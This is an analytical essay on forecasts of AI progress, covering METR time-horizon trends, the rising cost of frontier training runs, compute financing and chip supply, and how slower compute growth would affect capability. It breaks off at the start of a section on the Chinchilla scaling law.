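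Part of the gap could come from requests that no model could fulfil. Suppose 15 percent of real tasks are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed at 80 percent of all tasks, a model must then succeed at 94 percent of the possible ones. That cuts the 80% horizon from a quarter of h to a sixteenth, under the time horizon formula with β at 1. This would account for a factor of four, well short of 33. Most of the remaining gap is probably real. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

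A large gap in level need not mean slow growth, since a 12-minute horizon can double as quickly as a 12-hour one. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, ordinary work will have its own, slower trend. But four months at one company is a short record, and growth could be much slower than tenfold a year and still be far above 20 percent.

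Revenue gives the slow-growth view little support for now. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its business with companies doubled in the third quarter of 2026, EconoTimes reported. Even if the comparison is with a year earlier, that is growth of 100 percent a year. But revenue is only an indirect measure of the models' ability, because it also depends on prices and the number of customers. It could keep rising for years after models stopped improving, as more firms adopted them, or fall while models improved, if competition drove prices down.

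Slow growth is much easier to defend for productivity, meaning output per hour of work. Suppose 30 percent of an employee's time goes to tasks that AI can take over. If AI makes those tasks ten times as fast, a week's work takes 73 percent of a week, and output per hour rises by 37 percent. If a later model makes them a hundred times as fast, the work takes 70.3 percent of a week. That tenfold improvement in AI adds only about 4 percent to output per hour, because the other tasks now take up nearly all the time. Productivity would rise much more if the later model could also take over some of those other tasks, which depends heavily on how well it handles the messy work that benchmarks leave out.

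A forecast of ten to twenty percent a year could therefore be right about the extra output people get from AI but wrong about the models. The two claims need different evidence, because expensive training runs and scarce data limit how good models become, whereas slow productivity growth can come from work that AI doesn't do or from firms that take years to reorganise around it. Productivity in whole economies seldom grows by more than a few percent a year, so sustained growth of ten to twenty percent would be an extraordinary boom.

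### Which readings the 2026 data contradict

In 2026, the length of software tasks that frontier models can complete is growing much faster than ten to twenty percent a year. The uncertainties in METR's method are large, but not large enough to turn a tenfold rise into a 1.2-fold one. On the ECI the figure is about right, but it doesn't support expecting a slowdown, because a 15 percent rise from 174 would be 26 points in a year, nearly twice the recent trend.

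Growth of only ten to twenty percent a year is harder to rule out for judgment-heavy work and everyday office tasks, where METR has only begun to measure and Naam's record covers a few months. The data don't rule it out for productivity either. Pretraining loss can't settle whether growth is that slow because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on RL.

No measurement from 2026 rules out a later slowdown. METR says it has seen no sign of one in the time horizon, but a trend can look exponential until shortly before it slows. The time horizon is the most useful scale for a forecast about limits on the models themselves, and on that scale growth of ten to twenty percent a year would be a drastic slowdown. At roughly four ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, such growth would add only about half a point to one point a year to the index, compared with 14 points now. The limits on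 money, methods and data would have to cut the index's current pace by more than nine-tenths.

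## The rising cost of training and who can pay for it

Compute per frontier training run grows much faster than chips get cheaper, so at recent rates the cost of a run grows about 3.5-fold a year. Companies can cover this for a while by selling more or raising more capital, but the world economy grows by only a few percent a year. Eventually nobody can pay for a more expensive run, and from then on compute per run grows only as fast as chips get cheaper.

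If training costs keep multiplying, they will eventually exceed any budget, so the argument that cost will slow frontier AI is right in the long run. A forecaster also needs to know when costs will reach that point and how fast compute would still grow afterwards.

### What a training run costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public estimates. It covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

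A developer can reuse its chips after a run, so Cottier and colleagues charge each run only for the value the hardware loses while the run lasts. They assume that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve, which gives roughly

hardware cost of a run ≈ 0.32 × value of the hardware × length of the run in years

Training for three months on $1 billion worth of hardware would cost about $80 million, plus electricity. The most expensive training run identified was GPT-4's, which cost only about $40 million, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

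On this measure, the cost of a frontier run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues repeated the estimate using the prices that cloud companies charge for renting chips. This gave costs about twice as high but nearly the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year. The cost of a run is therefore much less certain than its growth rate. Extending the trend from GPT-4, they projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

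AI chips made up 44 percent of the cost of hardware and energy, on average. Other server components took 29 percent, the network linking the servers 17 percent, and electricity about 9 percent. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments, failed attempts and salaries. Staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of this total, and energy for only 2 to 6 percent. The staff figures are the least certain, because nobody outside the companies knows how much time each listed contributor spent on a model. For most of the models, the estimate assumes about a fifth of a working year per contributor.

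### Final runs, research and data centres

GPT-4 cost $40 million, $90 million or $800 million, depending on which costs are counted. The $90 million figure is the hardware cost of the whole development, including experiments. Arguments about whether anyone can afford the next model often go wrong by comparing different kinds of cost, such as the price of a data centre and the budget for a single training run.

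The final training run is usually a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that it took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and about 12 and 23 percent at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. The sample is small, but the pattern holds across three companies of very different sizes.

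Research is only part of what an AI company spends on compute, since it also runs its models for customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A data centre costs a similar amount but lasts for years and can serve many runs and customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, then $0.9 billion a year to operate.

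| What the figure covers | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | GPT-4 | $40 million |
| All final runs in a year | OpenAI, 2024 | About $500 million |
| All research compute in a year | OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion |
| All compute in a year, including use by customers | OpenAI, 2026 | About $50 billion |
| Building and equipping a data centre | One gigawatt | $38 billion |

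Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. The third-quarter figure exceeds the $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense that Anthropic reported for the entire first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

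Companies don't publish what a final run costs in 2026, but the method that Denain and Wu use gives a rough idea. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips, working at a quarter of their peak speed and rented at $2 an hour each, takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Other plausible speeds and prices give costs from $120 million to $560 million. Anthropic has not published exact figures for its models, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Their final runs therefore probably cost well under $1 billion each, even as Anthropic's total spending grew faster than the 2.4-fold trend. Its largest models may have cost much more.

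The final training run has not been the main strain on budgets. A company could also pay for larger runs by cutting other research. If it raised the final run's share of research compute from 10 to 50 percent, it could keep the run growing 2.4-fold a year for almost two years without spending more on research. But it would give up many of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

### Where the trends lead

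If a frontier run costs $1 billion in 2027, small differences in the growth rate soon matter a great deal:

| Growth in cost per year | Cost of a run in 2030 | Cost of a run in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0-fold | $8 billion | $64 billion |
| 2.4-fold | $14 billion | $190 billion |
| 2.9-fold | $24 billion | $590 billion |
| 3.5-fold | $43 billion | $1.8 trillion |

The growth rates in the first three rows span Cottier and colleagues' confidence interval, and the last row uses the faster rate that Epoch AI measured from 2020 onwards. Several companies could afford any of the 2030 costs. By 2033, the costs in every row but the first would be very hard for a single company to pay.

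The cost of hardware becomes a problem sooner. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates the cost of a complete training system, including the chips, buildings and other equipment. The systems that trained the leading models of early 2025 had about 100,000 chips and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. The system planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs keep growing at that rate, about 2.35-fold a year, a system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and thinks nobody will pay the 2030 figure unless AI has become vastly more useful by then.

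Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a much lower figure, about $200 billion for 2030. A large part of the gap comes from the growth rate. Epoch AI found that the price of the largest clusters had risen 1.9-fold a year, which is 13-fold over four years, compared with 30-fold at Nesov's rate. His rate is based on only two generations of hardware, so the lower figure seems the safer guide, though $200 billion is still close to 1 percent of US economic output.

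Nesov expects growth in the compute of training systems to slow from about 3.55-fold to only 1.4-fold a year once budgets stop growing. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years. One reader objected that chip factories would keep expanding and that chip makers would have to accept lower profits. The reader estimated growth of 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. Nesov replied that the avoidable profit margins could be removed only once, and that this would save less than three years.

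### Construction time, run length, chips and power

Spending could slow before the money runs out. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI doubt that investors will commit a trillion dollars at once to something with uncertain returns. They expect investors to scale up perhaps tenfold, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next step. Each step takes longer than the one before, because a developer eventually needs things that nobody has built yet:

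| Investment in compute | What has to happen | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

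Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute investment adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had around $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, its compute would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but the delays would push this back to about 2035.

This slowdown had not begun by late 2026, when OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Lead times can also be shorter than the table suggests. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

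The leading companies have grown quickly partly by taking over computing capacity that others had built or ordered. Anthropic now rents Colossus 1 from xAI, for example. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 percent and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world total grew threefold, their share would reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as total supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from roughly $1 trillion.

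The total supply of AI chips is also limited. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an analysis by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, explains why this growth may not last. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips and already devotes about half of its most advanced capacity to them. Until recently, production of AI chips could expand by taking over capacity used for phone chips. After one more doubling, TSMC will have to build new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML.

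Even at full capacity, ASML may be able to support only 20 percent more chip production a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30 percent a year, compute would grow by about 56 percent a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). 80,000 Hours treats this as a possibility and adds that trillions of dollars in AI revenue would give suppliers a strong incentive to expand faster. Scarcity has already raised prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year, whereas the cost argument assumes that computing gets steadily cheaper.

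Developers can't escape these limits by training for much longer. A company that starts a two-year run today is stuck with today's chips and methods, and a rival that starts later can overtake it. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve 4.2-fold a year (1.4 × 3) and a model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run of d years must start d years before that date, so

effective compute ∝ d × 4.2⁻ᵈ

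Effective compute is largest when a training run lasts a little over eight months. A two-year run would end with less than half as much. Lengthening runs from three months to eight is worthwhile, but a company can make that gain only once. If progress in chips and algorithms slowed, longer runs would make more sense, which would partly offset the slowdown.

Electricity is cheap compared with chips but slow to add. A one-gigawatt data centre is a $38 billion project that costs $0.9 billion a year to run. Even if all of that running cost went on power, doubling the price of power would add little to the total. The difficulty is finding enough power in one place. The power used by the largest training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year. On that trend, Epoch AI expects a single run to need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, although developers can split a run between several sites. 80,000 Hours calculates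 that, at current sales, AI chips will use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would take that to 40 percent and require so many new power plants that regulators and a shortage of skilled workers could easily delay them.

### Whether revenue can keep up

The cost argument assumes that AI companies will not earn enough to pay for the next step. Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the AI industry, has collected some of the best evidence for this. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

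Anthropic's finances looked no better at the time. It paid Amazon $2.66 billion for cloud computing in the first nine months of 2025, Zitron reported in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, published on Where's Your Ed At. At that pace, it would have paid Amazon about $3.5 billion for the year. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic's compute alone cost $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for running its models in 2025, or about $1.50 for every dollar of its $4.5 billion in revenue.

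Sales then grew far faster than most people thought possible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, after more than quadrupling in 2025. The combined figure is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. But this can't explain the growth, since both companies have grown several-fold.

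Anthropic's finances improved accordingly. In the first half of 2026 it spent about 55 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. The filing for its planned stock-market listing, published in October, shows a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but hardly any of that was money spent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company's rising value had forced it to revalue notes it owed to investors, and that its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion.

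The third quarter was less impressive. Revenue rose 45 percent in three months to $16.8 billion, a pace that would quadruple it in a year. But that is equivalent to $67 billion a year, only slightly more than the $65 billion annual rate reported for the end of July. Growth within the quarter may therefore have been slow, unless the July figure was too high. Mowshowitz blames models that customers disliked and strong competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again.

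If the trend in training costs continues, a final training run in 2030 would cost $14 billion. Research compute would cost about $140 billion if the final run is still a tenth of it, and adding inference in the proportion Anthropic had in 2025 brings the total to about $230 billion. If revenue grew by 50 percent a year from its August 2026 level, which would be a severe slowdown, OpenAI would earn around $200 billion a year by mid-2030 and Anthropic around $330 billion. OpenAI could then pay for most of the compute and Anthropic for all of it, though other costs would take up much of Anthropic's margin.

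The same calculation for 2033 starts from a $190 billion training run and implies that a single company would have to earn over $3 trillion a year, nearly 3 percent of what the whole world now produces. No business has ever earned close to that, and it could happen only if AI had taken over a large part of the world's paid work. You and Bye make a similar point about revenue. If it tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They do not expect this, and either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

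These calculations suggest that the money will eventually run out, but in the early 2030s rather than in 2027 or 2028. They assume that customers keep buying. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving, growth from new customers would fade within a few years. The technical ceiling would then limit funding as well.

### Who lends the money

Developers have to pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives, so they depend on outside funding. Until recently, much of it came from the profits of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres. Their capital spending was on track to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of these companies would exceed the cash their businesses bring in by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise new capital or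 draw down savings to keep expanding.

The Information reports that many people who build data centres now see capital as a tighter bottleneck than compute. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang estimates that data centres cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, meeting the demand that the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030 could cost about $7 trillion. The executives on The Information's panel came from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, cloud companies that are much smaller than Google or Amazon and find it harder to borrow.

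Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on one large case. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was below $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion plan for data centres, and lenders have since committed nearly that much. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits from the chip sale, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and it covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

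The largest portion with Broadcom's support pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 percent and is also repaid last. The 8.5 percent rate suggests that investors have real doubts about Anthropic, but they probably wouldn't have lent at that rate if they expected AI to collapse. The deal also weakens one of Edelman and Ho's assumptions, since the lenders committed the money before they saw what it would earn. They keep some control by paying it out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

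Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This seems right for the next year or two, but these arrangements also expose the lenders, suppliers and developers to the same risk. Broadcom's and Google's guarantees are worth least when the whole AI industry is struggling, which is when lenders would most need them. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to support more than 20 gigawatts in this way by the end of 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would be about $760 billion worth of data centres.

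Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's filing, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the company's success. The two figures probably cover different obligations. Even the smaller one is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can pay only if its sales keep growing. If they don't, spending could drop abruptly instead of leveling off.

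### What happens when budgets stop growing

Compute would keep growing even if spending on it stopped rising. Suppose the industry's spending on chips has been rising 70 percent a year, as the hyperscalers' capital spending has, and then stays flat. Suppose also that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, and that old chips stay in use. The total stock of compute would grow by about 81 percent in the first year, 63 percent in the second and 54 percent in the third, with the growth rate then gradually approaching 40 percent. Retiring old chips would lower these figures somewhat.

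If budgets stay flat, the compute used in a single training run grows by about 40 percent a year from the start. To slow that growth to between 10 and 20 percent, budgets would have to shrink by 14 to 21 percent a year, or chips would have to improve much more slowly. Chip makers might invest less in new designs if their sales stopped growing. If a dollar bought only 20 percent more FLOP each year, compute would grow by 20 percent a year on a flat budget.

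A crash in AI investment could cut budgets by far more than a fifth for a year or two. Some developers and lenders would go bankrupt, as railway companies did after the nineteenth-century booms. But their data centres would remain, and whoever bought them cheaply could keep training models there.

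## How far slower compute growth would slow capability

If training budgets stayed flat, the compute in a frontier run would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of the recent 4.5-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models growth in the time horizon as slowing in proportion to growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

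"Half as fast" means half as many doublings per year. Compute that grows 4.5-fold a year doubles 2.17 times a year, while compute that grows 1.4-fold a year doubles 0.49 times, or 22 percent as often. The formulas below measure all growth rates in doublings.

### Why the time horizon follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute (C) times algorithmic efficiency (A). From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew exponentially at steady rates. In the model, that can happen only if the time horizon is a power of effective compute:

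time horizon ∝ (A × C)^0.454

With ten times the effective compute, a model would have a time horizon 2.8 times as long. The exponent used to calculate this increase comes from an experiment on two model families.

Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute of their own (E). Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a company needs such experiments before it commits to a long and costly training run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Whitfill and colleagues describe the process with a standard formula from the economics of research:

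growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments speed up progress, but as algorithms improve, further improvements get harder to find. If E stayed constant, A would keep rising, but more slowly each year. A can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use an earlier estimate that λ/β is about 0.95, so algorithmic efficiency grows almost as fast as the compute for experiments. The two formulas together give

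growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of C + 0.95 × growth of E)

If a company devotes a fixed share of its research compute to training and the rest to experiments, training compute (C) and experiment compute (E) grow at the same rate. The time horizon then grows about 0.89 times as fast as research compute. A shortage of compute therefore slows growth in the time horizon both by making training runs smaller and by reducing the number of experiments.

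The model leaves out both human and AI researchers, so it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts would no longer hold if one began.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods, so A is constant. Each family's time horizons, plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, should therefore lie on a straight line, with the same slope for both families. The team ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

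A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta used the same training text for all sizes of Llama 3.1, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models grew. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent.

This is decent support for the power law, but it comes from only two model families, and neither was trained with the large-scale RL used for later frontier models. The experiment also can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, because it holds algorithms constant.

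### Delays under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's research compute. They reconstructed the figures since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and extended them to 2030 using the company's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. Under those projections, compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assume that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029 to 2030 rate.

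If compute growth slows, the model projects that AI systems will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-week horizon about two years later than they otherwise would. The delays are longer at higher reliability, reaching seven years for a one-month horizon at 80 percent success. Milestones reached before 2028 are barely delayed, but more distant ones are delayed more because much of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace.

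The nearer dates are already obsolete. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026, the best public models would go from 27-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, a full working week, in about two months, well before compute growth slows in OpenAI's plans.

### If spending stopped growing

The following calculation, which is not from the paper, applies the proportional rule to flat budgets. It starts from two doubling times, 3.6 months in November 2026 and seven months from 2019 to 2025, the period the model covers.

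| Yearly growth of compute | Doublings, compared with before | Growth of time horizon, from 3.6-month doublings | Growth of time horizon, from 7-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (recent rate) | 100% | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1.56-fold (chip factories near their limit) | 30% | 98% | 42% |
| 1.4-fold (flat spending) | 22% | 68% | 30% |
| 1.2-fold (flat spending, slower chip progress) | 12% | 32% | 15% |

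Flat spending would severely slow growth in the time horizon, lengthening a 3.6-month doubling time to about 16 months and a seven-month doubling time to about 31 months. On the faster trend, going from 27 hours to a working month of about 170 hours, or 2.7 doublings, would take about three and a half years instead of ten months. But the time horizon would still grow by roughly 70 percent a year on the faster trend or 30 percent on the slower one, which is too fast to fit a slow-growth forecast.

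By the same rule, the time horizon would grow by 15 percent a year if compute grew by about 10 percent a year from the faster starting pace, or 19 percent from the slower one. Budgets would have to shrink every year for compute to grow that slowly, unless chip improvement slowed too.

A crash followed by a recovery would slow capability much less. If a company lost three-quarters of its research compute and then resumed 4.5-fold annual growth, it would be back where it started in about 11 months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate a similar delay, about a year, from deliberately limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of AI companies' compute. That is also about a fourfold cut, since the share starts at 64 percent in their example of a company's compute use.

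### Whether the proportionality would last

The relationship between compute and the time horizon may be curved rather than straight. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed a curve, it fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (97 percent). On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the one before, so a slowdown would be more severe than the table suggests. The one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two. The evidence for the curve is weak, though, and frontier models have since improved faster than the straight line predicted.

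The slowdown would also be gradual. The formula for A gives the growth rate at which algorithmic progress eventually settles, and settling takes longer when compute grows more slowly. At 1.4-fold growth, the adjustment takes about 4.5 times as long as at 4.5-fold growth. If it now takes six months, it would take more than two years, and for much of that time algorithms would improve faster than the table assumes.

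Epoch AI thinks companies could reduce the effect of slower compute growth for a year or two by moving compute from experiments to training. Under the model's formula, raising training's share of research compute from 10 to 20 percent would lengthen the time horizon once, by about 30 percent.

### Whether algorithms can improve without more compute

The most questionable assumption is that algorithmic progress slows as much as compute does. Whitfill and colleagues infer from past data that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If that rate continued regardless of compute, flat spending would cut the growth of the time horizon to 58 percent of its former rate instead of 22 percent. The time horizon would then double about every 12 months, compared with every seven months before.

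The history of individual inventions gives some support to this milder outcome. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips could have developed about half of them. The compute used to develop a typical improvement has been growing 2.5-fold a year. On that trend it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which costs about $2 million at recent prices, and the largest companies can afford many experiments of that size.

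However, Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the testing at larger scale. The companies also spend billions of dollars a year on experiments, which they would be unlikely to do if a few chips worked nearly as well.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute, using data on wages, staff and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The elasticity of substitution is above 1 if extra labour can readily make up for missing compute and close to 0 if it can't. They estimated it at 2.58 in one version of their analysis and −0.10 in the other.

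The versions give different results because the second measures research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, and each experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow. But if growth in training runs and research budgets slowed together, that number wouldn't fall, so even the pessimistic version doesn't clearly predict slower algorithmic progress. The data are also too rough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute.

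Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also added human researchers to their model. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Based on their numbers, if that continued while spending on compute stayed flat, the time horizon would grow at about 33 percent of its former rate. If hiring stopped as well, the figure would be 19 percent, slightly worse than in the simple model. AI systems that do research could matter much more, because a company can add them without hiring anyone, although they need compute too.

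Algorithmic gains also appear to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. In an extrapolation to the larger training runs of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a change in how developers balance model size and data together made up 88 percent of the efficiency gains the paper could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

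If this is typical, algorithms appear to improve partly because training runs keep growing. Slower growth in compute would then reduce algorithmic progress even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted, and the proportional rule could hold for a different reason. However, this is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the analysis stops in 2023, before the rise of RL for reasoning.

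Davidson argues that the effect matters less when companies compare new algorithms with those of a year earlier. In a hypothetical example, the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones in a larger training run and 2.5 times as efficient at the old size. Algorithmic progress would slow without more compute, but most of it would remain. Companies could test this by training small models with their newest methods, and publishing the results would help narrow the 22 to 58 percent range.

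### Whether compute produced the recent gains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, make the strongest case that compute drove capability gains. They analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, and they warn that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute growth does.

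Their comparison probably overstates how much compute contributed to capability gains. They estimate that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Much of that increase was not growth at the frontier, because Llama 2 70B was much smaller than GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. The data also end before GPT-5, which probably beat GPT-4.5 with less compute.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points to a clarification that Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes RL, so RL compute doesn't explain why the estimates were too high.

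If outsiders overestimated every model's training compute by the same factor, their estimate of its growth rate would still be right. But if the error has increased over time, compute has grown more slowly than they thought, and each doubling of compute came with more progress. If training compute really grew threefold a year, the time horizon would keep 31 percent of its former growth under flat spending, instead of 22 percent.

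Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with the model, which counts experiments as well as training runs. A company could keep its final runs small, use most of its chips for experiments and still depend heavily on compute for better algorithms.

Compute can't explain all of the recent acceleration, though. Under the proportional rule, shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would require research compute to grow about 19-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so even with cheaper chips, their compute has grown less than sixfold a year.

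Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's investigators at Anthropic are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the company's acceleration. The investigators tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli replies that a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. After counting that extra compute, he puts AI's share below half.

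The rise of RL is another possible cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic did the same in late 2025, but each did so only once. That looks more like two companies adopting large-scale RL at different times than like AI steadily speeding up its own development. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original time-horizon paper, had already raised the possibility that training models to act as agents would give a one-time boost.

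*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. RL compute can grow much faster than a company's total compute only while it is a small share of that total. As of November 2026, the predicted slowdown had not appeared.

If RL caused most of the acceleration, the time horizon could go back to doubling every seven months even while compute kept growing. Flat spending would then slow the time horizon's growth to about 30 percent a year. If AI assistance caused the acceleration and keeps improving, the time horizon could still grow by well over 70 percent a year with flat spending.

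## Diminishing returns from pretraining

Developers could buy more compute every year and still see progress slow if each increase improved their models less than the one before. Researchers have a formula for how quickly the returns from pretraining diminish, and since November 2026 they have been able to compare it with loss measurements from two leading companies.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

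In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a scaling law to the results, which predicts a model's pretraining loss:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

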